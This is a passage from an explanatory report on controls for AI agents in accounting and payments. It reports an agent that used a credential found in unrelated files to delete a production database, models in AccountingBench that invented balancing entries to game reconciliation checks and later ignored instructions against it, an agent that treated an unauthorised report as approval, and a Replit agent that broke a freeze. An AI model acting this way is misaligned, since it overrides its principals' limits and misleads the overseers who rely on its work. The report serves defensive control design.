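Crane blames both Cursor and Railway, saying that Cursor sold safeguards that did not work, and that Railway accepted a destructive request with no check and kept the backups where the same request would delete them. Crane also wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers, and left for later the question of how responsible the model was. Railway accepts that its API and its token screen needed work, but stresses that nobody had told the agent to delete anything. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told Hackread that the real question was why anyone had given an agent production credentials without a "circuit breaker". PocketOS had not knowingly given the agent those credentials, but storing the token where the agent could read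 it had the same effect.

There is a strong case that the PocketOS incident was an access failure. A customer, antjanlaban, posted about mistakenly deleting a production volume through the same API call, and the post doesn't mention an agent. Amazon makes the same argument about Kiro, saying that a misconfigured role could cause the same trouble with any tool or none.

But the argument leaves out how the PocketOS request came about. antjanlaban meant to delete a volume and picked the wrong one. The PocketOS agent had a different task, but it searched unrelated files for a credential and used it for something its owner had not intended. A careful developer with a login problem in staging would be unlikely to do this. The loss of the database required both the agent's behaviour, which led to the attempt, and the token's scope, which allowed it to succeed. A firm that buys its agent from a supplier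 can rarely change the model's behaviour, but it can revoke a token in minutes.

Access controls also don't stop people from acting on an AI tool's wrong advice, as another dispute at Amazon illustrates. In March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an internal note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a trend of incidents. According to the note, junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior colleague to sign off such changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements. It said that only one of the incidents under review involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer wrong advice drawn from an outdated internal wiki. In that case the tool needed no access to production, because the engineer acted on its advice. The same could happen in a finance department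 if an employee posts a wrong entry because an assistant with read-only access recommended it.

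## AccountingBench: agents close a real company's books

People soon noticed when the agents at Replit, PocketOS and Amazon deleted something, but wrong ledger entries can go unnoticed for months because the ledger keeps working and its totals may still agree with the bank. In the summer of 2025, Penrose Labs published AccountingBench, an experiment in which language models kept a real software company's books over successive months. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) describes Penrose as a team of AI researchers in New York.

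### What a month-end close involves

A month-end close turns a month's activity into figures a firm is prepared to report. The bookkeeper records every transaction and assigns it to an account, such as rent or hosting. The bookkeeper then reconciles the ledger by matching it against bank statements and explaining any difference, and makes adjusting entries to move income and costs into the months they belong to.

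According to Lee's *AI In Accounting*, a summary of the experiment for an accounting firm's clients, the models struggled with accruals, deferred revenue and depreciation, and tended to fall back on the cash basis. If a customer pays $12,000 on 1 January for a year of software, the cash basis counts the whole $12,000 as January revenue. On the accrual basis, the firm records only the $1,000 it has earned by the end of the month as revenue, and the other $11,000 as deferred revenue, a liability for the service it still owes.

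### The test and its results

Penrose tested the models on a year of financial data from a company with millions of dollars in revenue, and compared their balances with those of a certified public accountant (CPA). Team members described the set-up on Hacker News. The ledger held the company's list of accounts and eight months of past transactions, so a model could look up how the company had treated similar bills. The model could query the data in SQL, a database language, and write Python programs and save them as new tools. The team cleared the model's working context every month, but let it look up its earlier decisions and comments.

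Each month the model had to reconcile the ledger with the bank and payment statements. It was allowed to leave a small difference if pending items explained it, such as a Stripe payout that had not yet arrived. The prompt also required the model to categorise every transaction properly and follow the company's past practice. Comparing balances cannot show whether it did either.

Public Accountant quotes Penrose as finding that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the CPA's after the first month, and a team member wrote that Claude and Grok 4 stayed within the CPA baselines for the first few months. Other models could not close even one month. Errors then compounded in all of them, until overall balances were more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars. One commenter on the published chart said Grok "fell off a cliff" in the last month. The chart overstates the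 models' typical accuracy, because Penrose ran each experiment three times and plotted the run with the highest final accuracy. A firm closing its own books would not know which run was the most accurate.

The team attributed the good first month to clean opening balances and past entries that the models could copy. In later months, a model might find that a bank account's opening balance in the ledger differed from the bank's figure by more than $100,000. It would then either do nothing or record the new transactions without removing duplicates, which made the following month even harder. If a tool failed two or three times, Claude also tended to abandon it for the rest of the session, even after fixing the fault.

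### How one month's error becomes the next month's problem

Each month's closing balance in a ledger is the next month's opening balance, so an uncorrected error carries forward. Suppose a firm's ledger and its bank both show $100,000 at the start of March. The firm takes in $10,000 more than it spends in March, $5,000 more in April and $8,000 more in May, and its agent makes one mistake each month.

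| Month | Bank balance at month-end | New mistake | Ledger balance at month-end | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $110,000 | Records a $4,000 customer payment twice | $114,000 | $4,000 |
| April | $115,000 | Omits a $1,500 payment to a supplier | $120,500 | $5,500 |
| May | $123,000 | Omits a $5,500 customer payment | $123,000 | $0 |

In March the difference is easy to trace because it equals the duplicated payment. In April the difference is $5,500, but it combines two errors from different months, so the agent would find nothing if it searched April's transactions for that amount. In May a third mistake happens to cancel the other two, so the ledger agrees with the bank for the first time even though it contains all three mistakes. If the firm counts each receipt as revenue and each payment as a cost, its profit is $4,000 too high in March, $1,500 too high in April and $5,500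 too low in May.

Errors rarely cancel out like this by chance, but an agent can get the same result by adding an entry of the right size. At the end of April, it could record a $5,500 bank charge that never happened, which would lower the ledger's cash to $115,000 and match the bank. If someone later correctly reversed the duplicated customer payment, the ledger would drop $4,000 below the bank and the check would fail. An agent that judged its work by the check would conclude that the reversal was wrong.

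### Entries made to satisfy a check

Some of the models in AccountingBench kept passing the reconciliation checks after they had lost track of the accounts. Penrose found that they were inventing transactions or pulling in unrelated ones to make the numbers add up. In one log, a model reported sign errors and then wrote, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference". AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means meeting the measure of success without doing the task. A team member thought the errors looked more like reward hacking than pure hallucination.

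Penrose added instructions against gaming the checks. The behaviour became less frequent at first, but the models eventually stopped following the instructions, much as Replit's agent violated Lemkin's freeze.

Penrose wrote in its report that a human accountant would never behave in these ways. Commenters on Hacker News disagreed, noting that bookkeepers invent balancing entries often enough to have a name for them, plug entries. The commenters have a point, so firms can adapt controls they already use on people, such as requiring a supporting document for every entry.

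A ledger with plug entries still balances because double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction in at least two accounts, with equal debits and credits. The invented bank charge adds $5,500 to costs and takes $5,500 from cash, just as a real charge would. Comparing the ledger with a bank statement is a stronger test because it uses outside evidence, but it checks only cash. If a model records the whole $12,000 subscription as January revenue, the cash balance is correct but revenue is overstated by $11,000.

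Neither test detects expenses recorded in the wrong category. Claude recorded a hosting bill, which is part of the cost of delivering the company's product, as an ordinary software subscription. The error didn't change total profit, but it made the product look cheaper to deliver than it was.

### How newer agents perform

The 2025 scores are out of date. That year, the accounting software company Digits tested 19 general-purpose models on classifying transactions, and none reached 70% accuracy, Public Accountant reported. In Digits' 2026 test, *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*, the leading models beat outsourced accountants on 2,000 transactions from four businesses.

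Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, found a larger gap on longer tasks. Mercor, a company that builds tests of AI models, hired 12 junior accountants to do four well-defined accounting tasks without AI. They averaged about 37%, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Twenty successes are too few to show that failures are rare, because an agent that failed one time in ten would still succeed 20 times in a row about 12% of the time.

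The tasks in Barton's study were simplified from a harder test, *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), in which nine models were given 160 tasks at ten invented companies, each at a month-end close. Experts planted contradictions in the companies' files and wrote criteria for each answer. Claude Fable 5 came first, meeting 56.4% of the criteria on average. Each model tried each task eight times, and no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right on every attempt. The scores are low partly because the researchers picked companies whose tasks were difficult for three leading models. The agents also could not ask a person for clarification.

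In one sample task, an agent reconciled an account but missed the error in it. A law firm had paid $23,500 to contract attorneys and recorded the money as an expense instead of an asset, costs advanced on a client's behalf. The model Muse Spark 1.1 compared the ledger account for such advances with the supporting schedule. Because the $23,500 was missing from both, each showed $0.00, and the model reported that they reconciled.

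Benchek and colleagues examined 74 failures of the three best models and found that none involved tool use. The agents usually found the right documents and then reasoned wrongly about them. The researchers also tried software that offered each agent only the tools it needed and validated each request before running it. Scores rose by an average of 1.2 percentage points. Such restrictions can keep an agent away from payments, but they don't improve its judgement about which account a cost belongs in.

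*FinBalance* (2026) tested how feedback on errors affects models' bookkeeping. Six models prepared balance sheets from sets of documents, some of which contradicted each other, and the best got 46% exactly right. When the researchers ran the models' entries through a ledger program and reported the differences back, the share of exact balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But smaller models' scores for identifying inconsistencies in the documents fell by 13 to 52 points. A firm that gives its agent this kind of feedback may therefore get more accurate totals but fewer warnings about contradictory documents.

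Agents have much less trouble with simple books. Kurkiewicz (2026), in *GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper*, had the open-weights model GLM 5.2 enter 59 real transactions for a small British company's quarterly VAT return. The net tax was 7 pence off the figure in the human-prepared return, and an audit of the model's reasoning and tool use found no overt cheating. The company, which makes accounting software, ran the model on a separate machine so it could not reach the correct answers. The model also received notes on circumstances that staff had had to work out for themselves.

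*Claude is my accountant now* (Moriarity, 2026) describes an informal test inspired by Penrose's. Claude Opus 4.5 prepared a year's accounts for a business with about $20,000 in revenue in under six minutes, after asking about its ownership and opening balance. Moriarity confirmed that the closing cash of $2,728.70 matched the bank and Stripe, and called the work excellent.

The check covered only cash, though. Cash had grown by $905.74 and the two partners had taken out $14,000. Together these make $14,905.74, the profit Claude reported. Moriarity had asked for accrual accounting, but the cash basis would give the same figures if the Stripe balance counts as cash. The figures may also be correct on an accrual basis, since such a small business might have had no unpaid bills or prepaid subscriptions at year-end, but matching the cash could not show whether they were.

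Results on broader sets of tasks fall between these extremes. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports on a test by DualEntry, another accounting software company, in which the best of 19 models scored 77.3% on 101 workflows. DualEntry's later update, *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026), ranked Grok first, with no model above 85%.

None of these later tests reran AccountingBench. Benchek and colleagues' test uses companies at a single month-end, and Kurkiewicz's uses a return for one quarter, so neither measures whether a newer agent's errors still build up over successive closes.

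### Permission to draft and permission to post

If software posts an agent's entries automatically whenever the accounts reconcile, the agent in effect approves its own work, because it can create the entries that make them reconcile. A reconciliation check shows that two numbers agree, but it doesn't replace approval by another party, who can ask for the evidence behind them.

An agent that can only draft entries cannot change next month's opening balance by itself. In the example, a reviewer at the end of March would see a $4,000 difference and a duplicated $4,000 payment before either reached the official ledger. By the end of May, the reviewer would see no difference, so the review needs to happen at least monthly, before the agent starts on the next month. Once the reviewer has closed March, the agent's credential should no longer allow changes to March.

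An opinion piece in Accounting Today objects that tests of a single agent leave out firms' review process, in which a second agent and then a person check for errors before they compound. The objection is fair if AccountingBench is treated as a forecast for a well-run firm. It is also a reason not to let the agent post entries without review, although human reviewers miss errors too.

Reviewing every entry would use up much of the time the agent saves. A firm could let the agent post routine items and hold for review any entry it creates to explain a difference. Xero's separate scope for manual journals helps, but an agent could still enter an invented bank charge as an ordinary bank transaction. A stronger rule would require each cash entry to match a line in the bank's own records, which the agent cannot edit, and allow each line to be matched only once. This would block the invented $5,500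 charge and the duplicated $4,000 payment. The rule is harder to apply to services like Stripe, which may combine many customers' payments into one transfer.

The agent also needs a permitted way to stop. If it can close the month only when the difference is zero, a plug entry is the easiest way to finish. The firm can instead let the agent leave the difference open, note what it has tried, and pass the account to a person.

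An agent should not decide whether someone has given approval. In one of Benchek and colleagues' tasks, an organisation held $15,000 that it could release only with a donor's written authorisation. Claude Fable 5 found a report by the programme director, treated it as the donor's authorisation and released the money. An accounting system could have prevented this by recording the approval in a field the agent had no permission to change, and refusing to post the release while that field was empty.

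## Citigroup: three errors that passed human checks

Having another party approve an agent's entries only helps if that party notices the bad ones. Three errors at the US bank Citigroup show how people can miss even enormous mistakes. None involved an AI agent, but they tested the kinds of control that firms now apply to agents. Court rulings, regulators' notices and press reports describe what the checkers saw.

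### Revlon, August 2020: three approvals of one mistake

Citibank, the group's main banking unit, administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It also sent them about $894 million of its own money, which was the entire outstanding principal, three years before the loan was due.

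The Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the appeal ruling in the lawsuit that followed, explains how this happened. Some lenders were swapping their share of the loan for a share of a new one, and Revlon had decided to pay every lender the interest accrued so far. The easiest way to do this in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, was to enter it as a repayment of the whole loan. Staff then had to direct the principal to an internal "wash account" to keep the money inside the bank.

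Flexcube sent money out of the bank by default. To hold back the principal, staff had to enter the wash account in three fields, called "principal", "front" and "fund". They filled in only the "principal" field, whose name suggests that it would be enough.

Citibank's "six-eye" procedure required three people to approve such a transaction. One entered the payment, another verified it, and a senior manager gave final approval. All three believed the single field would keep the principal in the bank. Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank but, according to the trial judge, Jesse Furman, did not give the amount. The staff expected the interest to leave the bank, so the warning seemed consistent with the payment they intended.

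If three approvers each miss one bad payment in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one bad payment in a thousand will get past all three. At Citibank, all three people misunderstood the same setting, so the second and third approvals added little protection.

Citibank could have made a more independent check by comparing the money it received from Revlon with the total about to leave the bank. Revlon had sent only enough to cover the interest, roughly $8 million, while the outgoing total was roughly $900 million. A reviewer could have seen the difference without knowing what Flexcube's fields did.

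Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for the principal back. Some lenders returned it, but ten investment firms kept about $500 million. Revlon's finances were weak and its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value, so full repayment was a windfall for these firms. In February 2021 Furman ruled that they could keep the money, under a New York rule that can protect a creditor who is paid by mistake. The Second Circuit overturned that ruling in September 2022, holding that the firms had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to repayment.

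Bloomberg's *Citigroup’s $900 Million Revlon Blunder Ends With a Dismissal After Bank’s Victory* reports that all ten agreed that December, 28 months after the transfer, to return what they still held. Lawyers for both sides told the court that about three quarters of the mistaken payments had already been returned (Insurance Journal, 2022).

### London, May 2022: warnings and blocks

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order system, PTE, let traders enter either the value of a basket of shares or the number of units of an index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units, which created sell orders worth $444 billion across 349 stocks. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, later fined the firm, and its *Final Notice* (2024) explains the fine and describes what happened next.

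The trader checked the size of the basket. One field on the screen normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price, but a price feed was down and PTE used −1 as the price. The field therefore displayed −58,000,000, and the trader saw the number they expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

PTE then opened a pop-up window listing 711 alerts. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms, counts 65 hard blocks, which stop an order and which a trader cannot override. That leaves 646 soft blocks, warnings that a trader can dismiss. The window showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader dismissed every warning at once without scrolling down. The warning about the basket's total value would have been the most useful, but it contained no figure because of the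 missing price data. A final box did show a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in PTE cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| The execution system began selling, then suspended them | 242 | $163 billion |
| They stayed open until the trader cancelled the basket | 42 | $24.6 billion |

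The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes. It would probably have sold far more if the trader had not chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the day. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million.

PTE's hard blocks applied to each stock separately, with limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares. The 291 orders that passed these limits added up to $196 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but nobody had extended it to London. The FCA concluded that this block would have cancelled the whole basket. Citigroup added it in London eleven days after the error, and cut the limit for a single stock to $250 million.

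The people watching for bad trades didn't catch the error either. The team that normally watched these orders had handed the monitoring to another desk because of staff leave, and that desk did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A second team's software filtered out most of the alerts that orders had been suspended, and the team's email arrived 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket.

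The trader found the mistake by looking at a different system that measured the desk's market exposure. It should have shown a long position of about $1.1 billion, but it showed a short position of $800 million that was growing. This system did not repeat the false figure on the order screen, so it gave the trader an independent check.

The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, each after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly told the firm that its trading controls were poor.

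### The $81 trillion credit, April 2024

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a reprinted Financial Times report, traces the error to four payments to an account in Brazil. A sanctions filter had stopped them in March, and they remained stuck after staff cleared them. The bank's technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete.

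A second employee checked the transaction and also missed the error. The bank processed it at the start of the next business day, and 90 minutes later a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Staff reversed the entry several hours after that.

No money left the bank. Gulf News' *Citi accidentally credits client account with $81 trillion* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the error was between two of Citigroup's own ledger accounts, that the bank could not have executed a payment that large, and that other controls would have stopped any funds from leaving.

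Citigroup also noticed the Revlon error within a day, but by then the money was in the lenders' accounts. Checking for mistakes after approval can therefore work well for entries that stay inside a firm's ledger, but it works for payments only if the firm holds them long enough for someone to look. The $81 trillion entry waited overnight between approval and processing, and a program could have compared the amount with the original instruction for $280 during that time.

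The size of the error also made it easier to find. A credit larger than the bank's total assets obviously distorts its balances, whereas a $280 payment entered as $2,800 might have gone unnoticed for weeks. Finance agents are much more likely to make errors of the smaller size.

*Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) reports that experts consider mistakes on this scale extremely rare. Smaller ones are more common at Citigroup, where an internal report seen by the Financial Times counted 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 the year before. Former regulators and bank risk managers called these unusual for a US bank. Banks don't have to report near misses, so there are no comprehensive figures for comparison.

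That same April, an employee in Citigroup's wealth business pasted an account number into the amount field and nearly moved about $6 billion to a customer's account. According to *Citi's wealth unit reports $6B near miss* (Gillespie, 2025), the bank has since introduced a companywide tool to vet large, unusual payments and has fully automated the process behind the $81 trillion credit.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

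Citigroup's approvers were handling transactions that colleagues had prepared. People who supervise AI agents may see many more requests. A coding agent can ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Security researchers call it approval fatigue when people stop paying attention to what they approve.

The best-known figures concern Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, put the figure at 97%. Auto mode, which Anthropic launched in March 2026, uses a classifier, a separate AI model call, to decide on most risky actions in place of the user.

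A high acceptance rate does not by itself show that people are careless, because most requests may deserve approval. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are harmful. A careful reviewer who refuses nine of the harmful requests and nothing else approves 99.1% of the total. A careless reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random approves only 97%, but on average stops fewer than one of the ten harmful ones.

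Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they look harder at a plan than at a single command. But a plan gives people more to disagree with, including matters of taste, so part of the gap may not be due to closer attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing confidence in the agent.

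To measure how carefully people review permission requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

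This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the acceptance rate, though it probably overstates the problem for finance. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no project of their own at risk, whereas a finance manager may have to answer for a bad payment. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. Still, Citigroup's staff had a lot at stake and missed errors of hundreds of millions of dollars.

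Auto mode also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted. It usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Claude Fable 5 made a similar error in the accounting test when it mistook a director's report for a donor's authorisation. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

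### What approvers see

Attention is of limited use if the request lacks the information needed to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

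*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most approval prompts in products on the market consist of a raw command on a single line. In a finance department, the equivalent would be a request to "post batch 4471" that doesn't list the suppliers or the total.

A better display may not make approvers much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. With the existing display, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. A firm that judged such a display by whether its approvers liked it could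 easily conclude, mistakenly, that it had made approval safer.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) helps explain why. Its 36 participants ran tests and inspected the agents' code, but did not run the check that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more of the defects on some tasks than on others. The London trader made a similar mistake by checking the one number on the screen that could not reveal the error.

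An invoice approver should therefore see the supplier's original document beside the draft entry, not only the agent's summary. If the agent misread $12,400 as $14,200, its summary will repeat the wrong figure. Anthropic applies the same idea to auto mode by hiding Claude's explanations from the classifier, so that they cannot bias it toward approving an action. The classifier performed worse when its input included Claude's explanations and tool results.

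### Fewer approvals, firm limits and tests of the approvers

One remedy is to have people review fewer, better-chosen actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first refuses anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone.

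Suppose a firm receives 1,000 invoices a month and properly reviewing each one takes five minutes, or about 83 hours in total. The firm could reject any payment to a bank account that changed within the past week, and let the agent post small invoices that match both a purchase order and a delivery record. If that left 60 invoices for a person, reviewing them would take five hours. The saving depends on sorting the invoices correctly, because if the rules treat a bad invoice as routine, nobody will look at it until someone reconciles the accounts.

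Having people approve a plan instead of each step also reduces the number of requests. This fits the finding that users push back on plans, but the agent may depart from the plan or carry it out badly, so the system has to tie the approval to the exact entries that follow. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses the opposite problem, in which steps that each look harmless cause harm in combination. It proposes linking each request to the agent's earlier actions and showing the approver their combined effect. The approver could then see, for instance, that the agent is about to pay a supplier it created an hour earlier.

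*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether an action can be undone. A finance system could do this easily, because it already distinguishes between saving a draft, posting it and paying it.

For large errors, a limit on the amount is more dependable than a person's attention. The limit should be a hard block that neither the agent nor the person using it can raise. The London error also shows why a firm needs limits on totals as well as on single items. An agent limited to $20,000 per payment could still send out $950,000 in a day by making fifty payments of $19,000. A daily limit of $100,000 would stop it after the fifth payment.

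A tight limit delays legitimate large payments until someone with authority raises it. Loosening the limit avoids those delays but lets larger errors through. Citigroup's $4 billion limit is almost 70 times the $58 million the London trader meant to sell, so a $3 billion basket entered by mistake would still pass. No limit on amounts will catch an agent that enters a $12,400 invoice as $14,200. Firms also have to review their limits. In March 2020 the London brokerage raised the price move that would suspend trading in a stock from 5% to 15% because markets were volatile, and it did not review the new level until after the error two years later.

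Since people remain responsible for errors of that size, a firm needs to know how many they catch. It can adapt Anthropic's experiment by occasionally placing a false invoice in the approval queue, such as one with an altered bank account or one from a supplier that delivered nothing. The system must discard the invoice even if the approver accepts it, so that the test never reaches the ledger or the bank. Comparing results from early and late in a session would show whether approvers tire as the testers did. If they do, shorter sessions might help.

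A few tests are not enough to judge one person, but pooling a team's results gives a more reliable estimate sooner. The false invoices also need to vary and resemble the agent's real mistakes, because approvers who learn to look for an altered bank account may still miss a cost in the wrong category.

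## How accounting and payment software holds an agent's work for sign-off

Well-designed accounting and payment systems let an agent propose a transaction but not complete it. The agent prepares a record, a person approves that exact record, and a separate program carries it out. This guards against the software paying a different amount from the one the approver saw, or paying it twice, which careful review alone does little to prevent.

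### The $12,400 invoice from draft to payment

The agent reads the supplier's PDF and sends the accounting system a draft with the supplier, the amount and an expense account. To build the record that the approver will see, the system looks up the supplier's bank account in the firm's own list, attaches the original PDF and the delivery record, and saves everything as version 1. It also calculates a hash, a short string derived from the record's contents. If anyone changes one digit of the amount, the hash changes, so a program can later check whether the record is still the one the approver saw.

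The approver compares the draft with the PDF and approves it. The system stores the approval separately, with the hash, the approver's name and an expiry time. A posting service, an ordinary program with no language model, checks the approval and posts $12,400 to the ledger. A payment service then instructs the bank. Each party has its own credential.

| Party | What its credential allows | What its credential does not allow |
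|---|---|---|
| Agent | Reading invoices, creating drafts | Approving, posting, paying |
| Approver | Approving or rejecting a record | Editing the record under review |
| Posting service | Posting a record that has a valid approval | Creating approvals, changing records |
| Payment service | Paying a posted invoice | Changing the payee or the amount |

If a hidden instruction in the PDF takes over the agent, the agent can at most add a bad draft to the queue. The approver may still miss it, as Citigroup's approvers missed far larger errors. The two services also need protection, because anyone who controls the payment service can send money. They should therefore be small programs that each do one job and never read a supplier's text.

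The approval has to be stored outside the agent's conversation. When a conversation grows too long for a model, the surrounding software often replaces the older parts with a summary. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which such summaries kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. An agent told in the morning to "pay nothing before the controller signs" may no longer have that instruction in the afternoon. The paper recommends keeping active approvals in a separate store that the agent cannot modify.

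### What an approval should cover

In the simplest design, an approval is a yes-or-no field on the invoice. If the approver ticks the box at 10:00, the agent changes the amount to $14,200 at 10:05, and the posting service reads the approval at 10:10, the firm pays an amount nobody approved. If the approval instead contains a hash of the invoice as approved, the edited invoice no longer matches it, so the approval lapses and the invoice returns to the queue.

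The hash must cover everything that determines where the money goes. If the record contains only "supplier 118", someone can change that supplier's bank details after the approval without altering the record. But if the hash covers too much, even correcting a typo in the description would require a second approval.

An approval should also work only once. Otherwise a program could make a $12,400 payment several times on one approval. The log that Shah and Kathrotia propose records how many times the system has used each approval, so an auditor can find any that it used more than once.

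Expiry limits how stale an approval can become. The payment company Stripe cancels an agent's request if nobody approves it within 14 days. *Approving agent initiated transfers*, a help page for a service that lets agents move money, gives a limit of 24 hours. Under that limit, a request made on Friday evening would lapse before Monday, which is inconvenient but safe. Both limits apply to requests still waiting for an answer, so an approval already given needs its own expiry time if the payment does not follow at once.

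The system should check authority again when it executes the payment, because circumstances can change even within a short period. The payments company Lightspark does this for agents' actions. Between the request and the approval, someone may have paused the agent or reduced the customer's limits, or another payment may have used up the day's allowance, so Lightspark warns developers that an approved action can still fail.

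EU payment law applies part of this design to electronic payments. Delegated Regulation 2018/389 requires the payer's bank to show the payer the amount and the payee, and to produce an authentication code specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code, and the bank may accept each code only once. Lawyers and banks call this dynamic linking. A fraudster who intercepts the code for a €12,400 payment to one supplier can't use it to send €14,200 or to pay somebody else.

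For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the list of payees. If a batch pays €12,400 to one supplier and €3,000 to another, swapping the two amounts changes neither the total nor the payees, so a firm's own approval should lock the payee and amount on each line. The EU rule does not cover the ledger account or the evidence behind an invoice. It exempts some corporate payment systems that regulators consider equally secure, and a company's agent may well pay through one of them.

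### A retry that pays twice

Suppose the payment service sends an instruction for $12,400 and the bank pays, but the connection fails before the reply arrives. The payment service cannot distinguish this from an instruction that never reached the bank, so it sends the instruction again. If the bank treats each attempt as a new payment, it pays another $12,400 for every retry it receives.

| Attempt | What the payment service sees | Total paid without a key | Total paid with the same key each time |
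|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No reply | $12,400 | $12,400 |
| 2 | No reply | $24,800 | $12,400 |
| 3 | Confirmation | $37,200 | $12,400 |

The key in the last column is an idempotency key, a unique label that makes it safe to repeat a request. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains how these keys work in the first version of the company's API. Stripe saves the result of the first request with a given key. If a later request has the same key, Stripe returns the saved result without repeating the operation, or returns an error if the amount is different.

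The idempotency key must identify the payment, not the attempt, so the payment service could derive it from the approval number. Letting the agent choose the key would be unwise because, after an error, it may create a new request with a new key. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* warns that a new key can start a second operation.

Keys also expire. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in version 1 of its API and recognizes them for 30 days in version 2. If a payment service loses its connection at 5 p.m. on Friday and retries at 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours have passed, and Stripe may process the payment again under version 1. Stripe tells developers to stop retrying after 24 hours and check its records for the outcome of the original request.

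Limiting each approval to one use can conflict with retrying failed payments. If the payment service pays first and crashes before marking the approval as used, the approval still looks unused and could be used again. If it marks the approval first and crashes before paying, the supplier gets nothing. A common solution is to mark the approval as used and save the payment instruction, with its key, in a single database transaction. The service can then send the saved instruction as often as necessary, because the key prevents duplicate payments.

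To catch a supplier's invoice that arrives twice and becomes two drafts, the accounting system needs to compare supplier names and invoice numbers. An idempotency key does not catch the duplicate because each draft has its own approval and key.

### Checking authority at the moment of the change

Even if the posting service checks an approval shortly before posting an entry, the approver may withdraw it in the fraction of a second between the check and the posting. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization, in which the system verifies authority in the same indivisible step that makes the change permanent. In a ledger, one database transaction would check the approval and post the entry, so that either both succeed or neither does.

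Under this design, every change needs a complete justification. Paying the invoice would require a still-valid approval of that exact payment, given for the current version of the record. The request must match what the approver saw, any required step such as a delivery check must be complete, and the agent's task must not have been cancelled.

These facts must all belong to the same approval. Suppose Ana approves version 7 of an invoice, someone edits it, Ben approves version 8, and Ben then withdraws his approval. If a program checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version, Ana's approval passes the first check and Ben's passes the second, even though nobody currently approves version 8. Santos-Grueiro found this fault only in constructed cases, so it may be rare in practice.

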